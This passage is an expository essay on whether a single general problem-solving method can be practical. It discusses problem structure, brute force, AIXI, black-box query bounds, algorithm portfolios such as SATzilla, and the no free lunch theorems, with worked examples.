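# Can One General Method Solve Every Problem? Problem Structure, Brute Force and AIXI

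## The argument against one method for every problem

A general problem-solving method is a procedure that people can apply to many kinds of problem without redesigning it for each one. Computer scientists have looked for such methods since the 1950s. Many of them doubt that any single method can be practical for all problems, because the fast solutions they know of exploit something special about each problem. Their argument has three premises, and most of the dispute is about the third.

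Much of the discussion concerns optimisation problems, in which the task is to find the best option by some measure. For example, a courier might want the shortest route through twenty addresses. The search space is the set of all candidate answers, which in this case are the about 2.4 billion billion orders in which the courier could visit the addresses. Brute force means trying the candidates one after another, like trying every key on a ring.

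*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey Marvin Minsky submitted in 1960, calls every problem with a checkable answer trivial in one sense, because brute force, a blind search through all the possibilities, will find any solution that exists. Minsky estimated that this search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess. Even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to complete the chess search, so faster hardware alone does not help.

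Structure helps a solver. It is any regularity of a problem that lets the solver skip candidates or infer untested values from tested ones. A dictionary's structure is its alphabetical order, so a reader looking for "tulip" who opens the book at M can ignore everything before it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976) gave a more striking example in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a 64-square checkerboard, and the problem is whether 31 tiles, each two squares in size, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would eventually settle the question, but the colours of the squares make this unnecessary. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

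The argument against a universal method runs as follows.

1. Solving hard problems efficiently requires exploiting their structure.
2. A universal method has no problem-specific structure built in.
3. A method cannot exploit, at acceptable cost, structure that its makers did not build in.

Therefore, committing to one universal method is impractical.

Premise 1 is well supported. Newell and Simon imagined solutions scattered at random through a search space, and observed that no solver could then beat another except by luck. (The no free lunch theorems later gave a related idea a mathematical form.) Even methods that seem to assume little depend on structure. Minsky's example was hill-climbing, in which a solver tries to get the highest possible output from a black box with several dials. It nudges each dial, sees which way the output rises, moves a little in that direction and repeats until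 nothing improves. The effort per step grows only in proportion to the number of dials, but the method depends on similar settings giving similar outputs. In many hard problems Minsky instead found what he called mesas, where a small change in a setting either does nothing or changes the output completely, so a solver taking small steps wanders aimlessly. He doubted that any one simple mechanism would yield an efficient general solver.

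At first sight, premise 2 is close to a definition. The argument's first problem is premise 3. Newell and Simon set three conditions for intelligent search: the search space has some pattern, the solver can detect it, and the solver changes what it tries next as a result. None of these requires anyone to have known the pattern in advance. They gave the example of simple equations, such as 7X + 3 = 2X + 18. One solver could try number after number. A better one subtracts 2X from both sides, then 3, then divides by 5, and gets X = 3 without trying any wrong values. Its makers supplied the rule, true of all such equations, that making the same change to both sides preserves the solution. The solver itself found that it had to remove 2X from this equation, by comparing the equation with the form of an answer. On this account, a solver may remember the information that guides its search or extract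 it from the task.

We therefore need to distinguish two senses of "structure-blind". A method is structure-blind by design if its makers built in no knowledge of the particular problem, though it may discover regularities as it runs. It is structure-blind in operation if it never uses regularities, as when it tries candidates in a fixed order. A method that is blind only by design is like a visitor who arrives in a city without a map but may notice, as she walks, that the house numbers rise away from the river. Premise 2 establishes only blindness by design, but the conclusion needs something much closer to blindness in operation, so premise 3 has to justify the step from one to the other.

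AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that follows a single rule in every computable environment and does well in all of them if computing time is unlimited. Hutter built in no knowledge of any particular environment, so the agent learns whatever regularities it uses from its observations and rewards. AIXI would therefore contradict premise 3 if the premise did not include the words "at acceptable cost". As written, the premise may still be true, because no computer can run AIXI exactly. AIXI does not contradict premise 1, since it exploits structure as thoroughly as anything could.

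AIXI also raises a doubt about premise 2, and seeing why takes some vocabulary from the theory of computation. A program is a finite list of instructions, like a recipe. A universal computer is a machine that can run any program, much as a phone becomes a calculator or a map depending on the app. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer *U*:

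K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of an object *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* on a given universal computer. Similarly, a knitting pattern for a striped scarf fits on one line ("two rows red, two rows white, repeat"), however long the scarf. If the knitter chose the colour of each stitch by tossing a coin, the pattern would almost certainly have to list every stitch. Switching to another universal computer changes K(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two machines. No program can compute K(*x*) for every *x*.

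Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of the data over others that fit equally well. Suppose a friend has turned up late five times running. "She is usually late" and "she is late on exactly those five dates" both fit the record, yet almost everyone expects her to be late again. A prior expresses such a preference as probabilities assigned before seeing the data. For example, a doctor in Oslo who hears of a fever gives flu a higher probability than malaria before examining anyone. AIXI's prior favours environments that short programs can generate, and halves the weight for every extra bit of program length. This prior contains no knowledge of any particular problem, so premise 2 holds if read literally. But it is still an expectation about what problems are like, so a critic can fairly ask whether AIXI has structure built in.

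People also mean different things by "general". A method is eventually general if it succeeds on every problem given enough time. It is efficiently general if it does so nearly as fast as a specialist, a system built for that kind of problem. It is general by learning if it can learn to succeed on problems its makers did not prepare it for, even though it starts out much worse than the specialists.

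A combination lock shows the difference between these meanings. If a lock has four wheels of ten digits, trying all 10,000 codes in order is certain to open it, in at most about five and a half hours at two seconds a try. The same procedure opens a ten-wheel lock in at most 634 years, so it is eventually general over all such locks. Suppose each wheel clicks faintly at its correct digit. A locksmith who knows this can set the wheels one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, so 40 for the small lock and 100 for the large one. Trying the codes in order can take 250 times as many tries on the small lock and a hundred million times as many on the large one. It is therefore not efficiently general, and its disadvantage grows with the number of wheels.

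A beginner who has never heard of clicking locks also starts by counting. If he notices the click after a few minutes, he is then as fast as the locksmith, although nobody built the trick into him. If the lock does not click, neither has any advantage over counting. The three-premise argument is strongest against the claim that a method can be both general and efficient. Someone can accept that argument and still defend a method that is general because it learns, provided the learning doesn't take too much time or computation.

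### From the General Problem Solver to domain knowledge

Newell and Simon had themselves tried to build a general solver, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they proposed with colleagues in 1957. It treated a problem as a starting expression, a target expression and a set of allowed rules for turning one expression into another. Its central technique, means-ends analysis, was to compare the current expression with the target, pick out a difference, and apply a rule that reduces it. This technique can solve the equation above.

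In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy wrote in 1986 that the General Problem Solver (GPS) had been unsuccessful as a general solver, because problems do not generally take the form of expressions to transform and most of the knowledge needed to solve them does not fit into transformation rules. He still credited GPS as the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from the subject matter. In *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson came to a similar verdict on Newell and Simon's research on human thinking. He judged that their search for general strategies had failed, though psychologists still use heuristic search, or selective trial guided by rules of thumb, to explain how people tackle unfamiliar problems.

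McCarthy also recalled an experiment that was more general than GPS and did far worse. A researcher named Friedberg represented behaviour as a computer program, which can express anything a computer can do, and had the system learn by changing the program at random and testing the result. The hardest task it learned was moving a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy explained that programs are an entirely general way to represent behaviour, but small edits to them are a very special way to change it, because a small change in what a program does seldom corresponds to a small change in its text. This is the same difficulty as Minsky's mesas. The failure is evidence against random editing, but it doesn't rule out a better way of searching among programs.

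Evidence for the opposite approach came from DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the fragments left when an electron beam breaks up a sample. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1970) quoted Newell's remark that there is "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". Newell reasoned that each condition added to a problem statement gives the solver one more thing to exploit. They estimated that DENDRAL's methods for one type of problem could run up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods. "General" here meant able to handle almost any organic molecule without rings, so the estimate applies only within one area of chemistry.

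Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) later showed how the number of candidates shrank in a typical case, the search for every molecule that could have the formula C₂₀H₄₃N.

| Information in use | Candidate structures |
|---|---|
| Topology alone | 42,867,912 |
| Chemical valences | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
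| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The last row slightly overstates how much knowledge helped, because some of the drop from a million candidates to one came from better data. That row adds a second measurement, the magnetic resonance spectrum, as well as the rules for reading it. Feigenbaum and colleagues had noted that human experts could not identify such molecules from the mass spectrum alone either.

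Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the Knowledge Principle from cases like this: a system performs a task at a high level mainly because of the specific domain knowledge it can use. They held that only a small portion of that knowledge carries over to other domains without losing most of its power. This adds to premise 1 a strong claim about where the structure has to come from. But the expert systems of the day failed badly just outside their specialty. A program for skin diseases, for example, might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore still sought generality, and wanted systems to fall back on broader knowledge and analogy in novel situations.

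DENDRAL already mixed general and specialist methods. It kept its general methods for the chemical families that had no specialist, and Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote another program that derived new specialists automatically from the theory of mass spectrometry. Nobody wrote those specialists' rules by hand, so this is a small working exception to premise 3, although it relied on a good deal of chemical theory that people had built in.

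Stuart Armstrong (2014) raised a broader version of this worry in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He asked whether a generalist might be "pitifully inadequate" beside a specialist, and whether every computable version of AIXI might be bound to perform poorly. He was still convinced that general intelligence is possible. One solution he listed was a system that is very good at writing specialised sub-programs. A commenter suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills, which would produce specialists without being generally intelligent itself. Either system would be general because it could learn. But Armstrong cautioned that writing good sub-programs for any domain might already require general intelligence.

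## How much a solver gains from knowing a problem's structure

Premise 1 is that solving hard problems efficiently requires exploiting their structure, and in some cases we can check this with arithmetic. The simplest setting is black-box optimisation, where a solver has to find the best input to a function but can only try inputs and see their values. Each try is called a query. Because the solver starts with so little information, mathematicians can often prove how many queries the best possible method needs. They can then suppose the solver knows one more fact about the function and work out how far that number falls.

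### Finding the best string of bits

Suppose the inputs are the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. One string scores 1 and all the others score 0. A failed try rules out only that string, so even a specialist has no structure to use and can't beat brute force. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) explains that the solver can do no better than try strings in random order without repeats. With |S| strings, this takes (|S| + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 6 × 10²⁹ here. A computer that tried a billion strings a second would need about 20 trillion years. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that this limit applies to every black-box method, including hill-climbing and methods that imitate evolution.

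Suppose the score of a 100-bit string is a constant plus a weight for each bit set to 1. The solver knows this but doesn't know the weights, some of which may be negative. It first tries the string of all zeros, whose score is the constant. It then tries the 100 strings that contain a single 1 and subtracts the constant from each score to get that bit's weight. After 101 tries it knows every weight, and the best string has a 1 wherever the weight is positive.

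Doerr describes a variant that flips one bit at a time and keeps every flip that raises the score. It also tries at most 101 strings, always including the best one. The variant works on a much wider class of problems, those in which each bit has one right setting and correcting it always raises the score, even if the size of the rise depends on the other bits. So a solver can get most of this gain without knowing the formula for the score.

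Part of the gain comes from how much information each answer gives the solver. Picking out one string among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, and a score with *k* possible values supplies at most log₂ *k* bits. If the score is the number of positions where a string matches a hidden target, it has 101 possible values, so each answer supplies at most 6.7 bits. By Doerr's version of this calculation, no method can guarantee an average below 15 tries. If the matches are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in an order the solver knows, the first score reveals the whole target, because every whole number has only one binary form.

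| What the score tells the solver | Tries needed for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| Whether the string is the winning one | about 6 × 10²⁹ on average |
| A constant plus an unknown weight for each 1 | at most 101 |
| How many bits match the target | at least 15 on average, at most 101 |
| Which bits match, through weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | at most 2 |

For the single winning string, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 99 tries. This is far too low because nearly every answer is 0, and an answer the solver could have predicted gives it almost no information.

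Query counts leave out the computing a solver does between queries. Doerr's example is equivalent to finding the largest group of people at a party who all know each other. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. With 100 guests, a solver can ask about each of the 4,950 pairs, work out the largest group, and confirm it with one more query, for a total of 4,951. But working out the group may take exponential time, meaning that each extra guest multiplies the work. A problem can therefore be hard even when a few queries give the solver all the information it needs, although a high query count still proves that a problem is hard.

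### Finding the lowest point of a function

The second example uses continuous inputs. A solver wants the lowest value of a function of ten variables, each between 0 and 1, to within an error ε. It knows only a bound *L* on the slope: the function changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any variable. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives a proof that with *n* variables the worst case takes at least

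(*L* / 2ε)ⁿ

evaluations. For ten variables, *L* = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, that would take about 3,000 years.

In the proof, an adversary makes up the function while the solver is asking about it. She divides the ten-dimensional cube into 100¹⁰ boxes with sides of 0.01 and answers 0 to every query. If the solver stops before testing every box, she announces that the function dips to −0.01 at the centre of an untested one. This is consistent with the slope bound and all her answers. Nesterov concludes that brute force, testing an evenly spaced grid of points, is the best method in the worst case for a solver that knows only the slope bound.

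Now suppose the solver also knows that the function is convex, or bowl-shaped: a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Suppose too that each query returns the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the climb at that point. The centre-of-gravity method queries the centre of gravity of the region that might still contain the minimum. Convexity guarantees that the minimum does not lie on the uphill side, so the solver cuts that side off and repeats with what remains. Every cut removes at least 37% of the volume, in any number of dimensions. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, proves that if the function's values lie between −*B* and *B*, the error after *t* steps is at most

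2*B*(1 − 1/*e*)^(*t*/*n*)

In our example the values span at most 2, so we can take *B* = 1, and 116 steps are enough.

The second solver also gets more information per query, a value and ten slopes instead of one number, but this explains little of the gap. If the function is smooth, a solver can estimate a gradient from eleven nearby values, which would bring the total to about 1,300 evaluations, still far below 10²⁰. Gradients would also be of little use without convexity, since the adversary could make the function flat at every point the solver tests.

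The count of 116 steps leaves out the work of finding each centre of gravity. Bubeck notes that this is itself very hard, and calls the method "basically always intractable". *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) also leaves out this work when it uses the method to bound the number of queries for a related class of functions. The ellipsoid method avoids computing centres of gravity by enclosing the remaining region in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose centre is easy to compute. By Bubeck's bound it needs about 1,290 steps in our example, and each step takes little computing. So convexity saves an enormous amount of work even when we count the computing.

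A solver that knows more about a problem's structure can solve it in fewer steps. Bubeck calls the black-box model "extremely wasteful" for many problems in machine learning, where the solver has the function's whole formula and doesn't need to probe it point by point. Interior-point methods, which use the formula, can cut the number of steps to roughly the square root of what the best black-box methods need.

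These results support premise 1, but an observation by Bubeck counts against premise 3. Many methods for convex functions require numbers such as the slope bound in advance. If these numbers are unknown, a solver can run several copies of the method in parallel with different guesses, which in theory increases the computation only by a logarithmic factor. For example, if the true bound lies between 1 and a million, about twenty guesses, each double the last, will include one within a factor of two of it. So a method can exploit some kinds of structure with little extra computation even if nobody built in the details.

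### Two kinds of logic problem, and planning

Structure matters both in black-box problems, where the solver can't see inside the function, and in problems the solver can read in full. In the logic problem 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each constraint requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For example, a party host might require that Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays home. In an XOR problem, each constraint instead fixes whether an odd or even number of the three guests come.

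The two kinds of problem look alike, and 3-SAT includes the XOR kind. An XOR constraint on three guests forbids four of the eight combinations, so four 3-SAT constraints, which forbid one combination each, can express it. But 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and its answers are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, which is a method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

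XOR constraints are much easier because they behave like equations. Suppose an odd number of Ann, Ben and Carla come, and an even number of Ann, Ben and Dan. Adding the two constraints cancels out Ann and Ben, so exactly one of Carla and Dan must come. Repeating this step, a procedure called Gaussian elimination, removes the variables one by one. According to *Entropic barriers as a reason for hardness* (2021), it solves a problem with *N* variables in time that grows at most as *N*³.

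In *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers* (2021), Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues compared six solvers that do not use Gaussian elimination, including a quantum annealer and a special-purpose chip. They tested them on random XOR problems in which every variable appeared in exactly three equations. The running time of all six grew exponentially. Adding 50 equations multiplied the typical running time by about 50 for the solver with the slowest growth, and by about 300 for parallel tempering, a standard method that makes random changes to many candidate solutions at once. Going from 100 equations to 150 multiplies the work of elimination by only about 3.4.

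Five of the six solvers received the problems in a translated form that disguised the equations. The sixth worked on the original constraints and its time also grew exponentially, so the translation alone does not explain the difficulty. Kowalsky and colleagues compare these problems to a golf course where the ground gives a player no hint of where the hole is. A solver that changes a few bits at a time gets almost no guidance, which is the same difficulty Minsky's mesas posed.

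Elimination loses its large advantage if the host makes a mistake and no guest list satisfies every constraint. It can report the contradiction, but it cannot find the list that breaks the fewest rules. *Exponential Complexity of the Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm for certain Satisfiability Problems* (2011) notes that no known polynomial-time method can do this. General solvers can still look for a list that breaks few rules. In tests on the same kind of XOR problem, *VeloxQ* (2025) reports high-quality solutions from two general solvers, though a third finished almost 15% from the optimum on large problems.

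Planning is more general and, in the worst case, harder. A planning problem consists of a list of facts that hold at the start, a goal, and a set of actions, each with conditions for using it and effects on the facts. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Those problems include every NP-complete problem, so a fast method for all planning problems would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The result holds even if every action has at most two conditions and two effects. Planning is hard partly because 100 facts allow 2¹⁰⁰ situations, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

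In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk studied how hard it is to decide whether some plan of limited size succeeds with at least a given probability when actions have uncertain results. They showed that for several kinds of plan this problem is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. The solver has to search among the plans, and evaluating even one of them can mean adding up the probabilities of a huge number of possible sequences of outcomes.

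Some kinds of planning can be much easier. Suppose a robot has to rearrange 100 blocks into new stacks, moving one block at a time. It can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most 200 moves. That plan may not be the shortest, but finding it requires almost no search.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The bounds in the last three sections describe the hardest problems in a class. They do not measure how hard a given problem is or how often hard ones occur. Li (2026) explains in *Oracle Complexity Lower Bounds* that such a bound is trivial for a single known function, because one possible method simply outputs that function's minimum. The bound is therefore only meaningful for a class of functions, and it depends on which class we choose.

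*Complexity and Simplicity of Optimization Problems* (Nesterov, 2012) gives an example of how much easier real cases of a problem can be than the worst case. The task is to divide stones with whole-number weights into two heaps of equal weight. The problem is NP-hard, and 100 stones allow about 10³⁰ divisions. But Nesterov shows how to count the solutions with an integral, which takes work proportional to the number of stones times their total weight. For 100 stones averaging a kilogram each, measured in grams, that is on the order of ten million operations. The method becomes hopeless only when the weights are enormous numbers, and Nesterov expects weights with a "real-life origin" to be reasonably small.

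A method designed for the worst case may also do badly on easier problems. Bubeck reports that people almost never use the ellipsoid method in practice. It shrinks the region left to search by nearly the same proportion at every step, so it is barely faster on easy problems than on hard ones.

The gap between theory and practice is clearest in solvers for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, which allows constraints of any length. Engineers use these solvers to check circuit designs, and they settle some formulas with more than a million variables, although nobody can guarantee good performance on every formula. Mathematicians can say little about which formulas will be easy, because most of the algorithms are too complex for them to analyse the average running time. But in some classes even the typical problem is hard. Kowalsky and colleagues deliberately chose a class of XOR problems known to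 defeat solvers that rely on small random changes. They drew individual problems from it at random, and the median running time grew exponentially for all six solvers.

### Choosing a solver for each problem

If different problems suit different methods, a user can keep several methods and choose among them. John Rice set out this idea in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1976). In his scheme, the user measures features of a problem and uses them to predict which algorithm will perform best.

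A portfolio is a collection of solvers with a rule for using them. For example, one solver might take one second on half of a set of problems and 1,000 seconds on the other half, while a second solver does the reverse. Using either solver alone takes about 500 seconds per problem on average. Alternating between them in short turns until one finishes takes about two seconds. A perfect selector, which always picks the faster solver, would take one second plus the time to measure the problem features it uses to choose.

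Running every solver in turn requires no knowledge of the problem, and universal search extends this idea to all possible programs. But the method gets slower as solvers are added. With a thousand solvers, it can take a thousand times as long as the best one. A good selector avoids most of this delay. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, Marić and Janičić, 2011) describes a SAT portfolio that chooses a solver based on how the available solvers performed on a large set of training problems.

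The best-known portfolio of this kind is SATzilla. It first runs a few solvers briefly in case the problem is easy. If they fail, it computes features such as the ratio of constraints to variables, predicts how well each solver would do, and runs the most promising one. SATzilla has been tested against other solvers in the annual SAT competition. According to *SATzilla* (2011), the competition judges solvers on speed and robustness over three categories of problem, and more than 30 solvers entered in 2007. Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze that year. Nikolić and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it regularly won in various categories. The medals don't measure how much time the selector saved, but they show that a portfolio could beat solvers that experts had spent years refining, even after spending time choosing a solver.

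Kowalsky and colleagues expect different solvers to suit different classes of problem, and suggest trying a suite of them on any given NP-hard problem. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* proposes that a person look at the proven query bounds for a similar problem and use them to choose a general type of algorithm.

A portfolio and its selector together are one method, so the conclusion of the three-premise argument needs more careful wording. Someone who installs SATzilla uses one program for every SAT problem, and this is practical. The program is general because its selector chooses a solver based on each problem's structure, so portfolios are no exception to premise 1. One method can serve many kinds of problem efficiently if it identifies each problem's kind, but a method that treats every problem in the same way is still impractical.

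Portfolios are also a partial answer to a recent argument for specialisation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a specialist will typically outperform a system that spends capacity and computation on unrelated tasks, and that generality is therefore intractable in practice. In a portfolio, however, the solvers that the selector doesn't choose take up storage and development time but hardly any running time. Covering more problems mainly makes selection harder, because there are more solvers to choose between.

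The selector's own limits are more serious. People choose the features it measures, and its predictions may fail on problems unlike the ones it trained on. It can also choose only from the solvers it has. Even a perfect selector would not have helped on the XOR problems, because all six solvers took exponential time on them. Adding Gaussian elimination to the portfolio, with a test that recognises XOR constraints, would solve those problems quickly, but somebody would first have to notice that the constraints are equations.

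## What the no free lunch theorems prove

Every method that has beaten brute force so far did so on a restricted class of problems, such as convex functions or XOR constraints. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods, including picking each new input at random, perform equally well when we average over every possible function. When the goal is to find the highest value, a method that moves downhill does as well on average as one that climbs.

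To state the theorem exactly, let *X* be a finite set of inputs and *Y* a finite set of values. A problem is a function *f* that gives each input one value, so there are |*Y*| to the power |*X*| problems in all. A search method queries an input, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen to choose an input it hasn't tried. After *m* queries it has a list of *m* values, and a performance measure *c* turns that list into a score, such as the highest value found. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, write the theorem as an equation. For any two methods *a* and *b*, any *m*, any *c* and any score *k*,

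Σ_*f* δ(*k*, *c*(Y(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ_*f* δ(*k*, *c*(Y(*f*, *m*, *b*)))

Here Y(*f*, *m*, *a*) is the list of values that method *a* gets from *m* queries on *f*, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation therefore counts the functions on which a method scores exactly *k*. If one method finds the maximum within ten queries on a million functions, every other method also does so on a million functions, though usually different ones.

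The theorem's sum gives every function equal weight, and *X* and *Y* must be finite, as they always are on a digital computer. The theorem counts only new queries, so repeating an old one doesn't add to a method's total. It doesn't count computing time, and Wolpert and Macready put measures based on it "outside the scope of our results". It also assumes that the solver can learn about the function only by querying it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of candidates by examining partial solutions, or to Gaussian elimination, which reads the equations.

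### A proof with three inputs

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C, and the solver wants to find an input with the value 1. There are eight such functions. We leave out the one that is 0 everywhere, which leaves seven.

Four of the seven functions have a 1 at whichever input the solver tries first. Say it tries A and gets a 0. Three functions are still possible: the 1 is at B, at C, or at both. Two of these three have a 1 at B, and two have a 1 at C, so the second try finds a 1 in two of them whichever input the solver picks. The remaining function takes a third try. That makes 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 tries over seven functions, an average of 11/7, or about 1.57. The solver can choose only which input to try first and which to try second, and neither choice changes the total.

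The table compares two search orders.

| Values at A, B, C | Tries in the order A, B, C | Tries in the order B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The totals are equal, but one order is faster more often than the other. The order A, B, C is faster on two functions, by two tries on one and by one try on the other. The order B, C, A is faster on three functions, by one try each. Wolpert and Macready call an imbalance like this a head-to-head minimax distinction. So someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind a rival could have a reason to prefer one method.

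The general proof uses the same idea. Of all the functions from *X* to *Y*, those that fit the answers to the solver's queries so far divide evenly over the possible values at any untried input, so each value is equally likely wherever the solver looks next. In *No Free Lunch*, a lecture on optimisation, Toussaint (2024) proves the result in a few lines and calls it "an almost trivial theorem". He thinks the hard part is deciding what to conclude from it.

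Igel and Toussaint also give a formula for how long the search takes. If *n* of the inputs are good, every non-repeating method needs on average

(|*X*| + 1) / (*n* + 1)

tries to find one of them, over all the ways of placing the good inputs. With three inputs this is 2 tries for a single 1, 4/3 for two and 1 for three, which again gives 11 tries over the seven functions. With one good input it gives the average of (|S| + 1)/2 tries for finding a single winning string.

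The condition about repeats matters. A solver that picks any of the three inputs at random each time, without remembering past tries, needs about 2.07 tries on average if we count repeats, compared with 1.57 for a solver that remembers. So remembering past tries saves queries without any assumption about the problem. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem doesn't cover methods that revisit inputs, as many methods in practical use do.

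*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) compared all 24 fixed orders of searching four inputs on all 16 functions with values 0 and 1. The results over the full set of functions agreed with the theorem. Sroka then made new sets of test problems by adding and subtracting the original functions, and some orders did consistently better than others on these new sets.

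### The version for learning

A learner has a different task from a solver. It sees a function's values at some inputs and has to predict its values at others. Wolpert proved no free lunch theorems for learning before the ones for search. The simplest version for learning can be proved by counting alone.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function *f* whose inputs and values are whole numbers from 0 to 18. We have seen that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11, and want to predict *f*(0). Each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion, have *f*(0) = 0, and the same number have each of the other 18 possible values. In general, if a function has *n* inputs and *k* possible values, and the learner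 has seen its values at *m* inputs, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and they split evenly over the *k* possible values at any unseen input.

Most people would guess that *f*(0) = 0, because *f*(*x*) = *x* fits the data. But so does

*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11),

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The added product is zero at all three points we have seen, and at 0 the formula gives 9. The data cannot decide between the two formulas. A statistician who starts by giving every function the same probability will still give each answer a probability of 1/19 after seeing the three values, and so has learned nothing about *f*(0).

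Holding back some data as a test doesn't solve the problem. If we draw functions at random from those that fit until one also passes a test on some further inputs, its values at the remaining inputs are still random. Another common remedy is to consider only a small family of functions, which is unlikely to contain one that fits many points by luck. The families *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ and *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ each have 361 members, one for each choice of the two coefficients. The first includes *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the second includes the rival formula. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning theory supports using a small family but doesn't specify which one.

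The learning version also covers rules that seem perverse. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a person who predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any rule that uses only the past mornings gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three and none right in one. This holds whether the rule is to predict the same as yesterday or the opposite.

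Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. The researcher holds back part of the data, checks which method predicts it best, and uses that method. In anti-cross-validation, the researcher uses the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all functions, the two procedures predict equally well at inputs outside the data. Wolpert accepts that no scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and describes cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method. He argues that this preference rests on a universally shared assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state mathematically.

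### Which sets of problems the theorem covers

Nobody needs a method for every possible function, so it matters whether all methods also perform equally on smaller sets of functions. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that when every function in a set is equally likely, all non-repeating methods perform equally by every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging any of its functions' values among the inputs always gives a function in the set.

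With three inputs A, B and C, the functions 1,0,0 and 0,1,0 and 0,0,1 form a closed set, since moving the 1 always gives another member. All methods need two tries on average to find the 1. If we remove 0,0,1, the set is no longer closed. A method that tries A and then B needs 1.5 tries on average, while one that starts with C needs 2.5.

Even with closure, a solver can learn from its queries. After finding two 0s in the three-function set, it can deduce that the last input has the 1. A tie requires only that what the solver learns never favours one untried input over another.

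Closed sets are rare. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint count them by grouping functions that are rearrangements of one another. For three inputs with values 0 and 1, there are four groups, one for each number of 1s from zero to three. A closed set must contain all of a group or none of it, so only 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of these eight functions are closed.

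| Inputs | Functions | Non-empty sets of functions | Closed under permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 255 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 511 |

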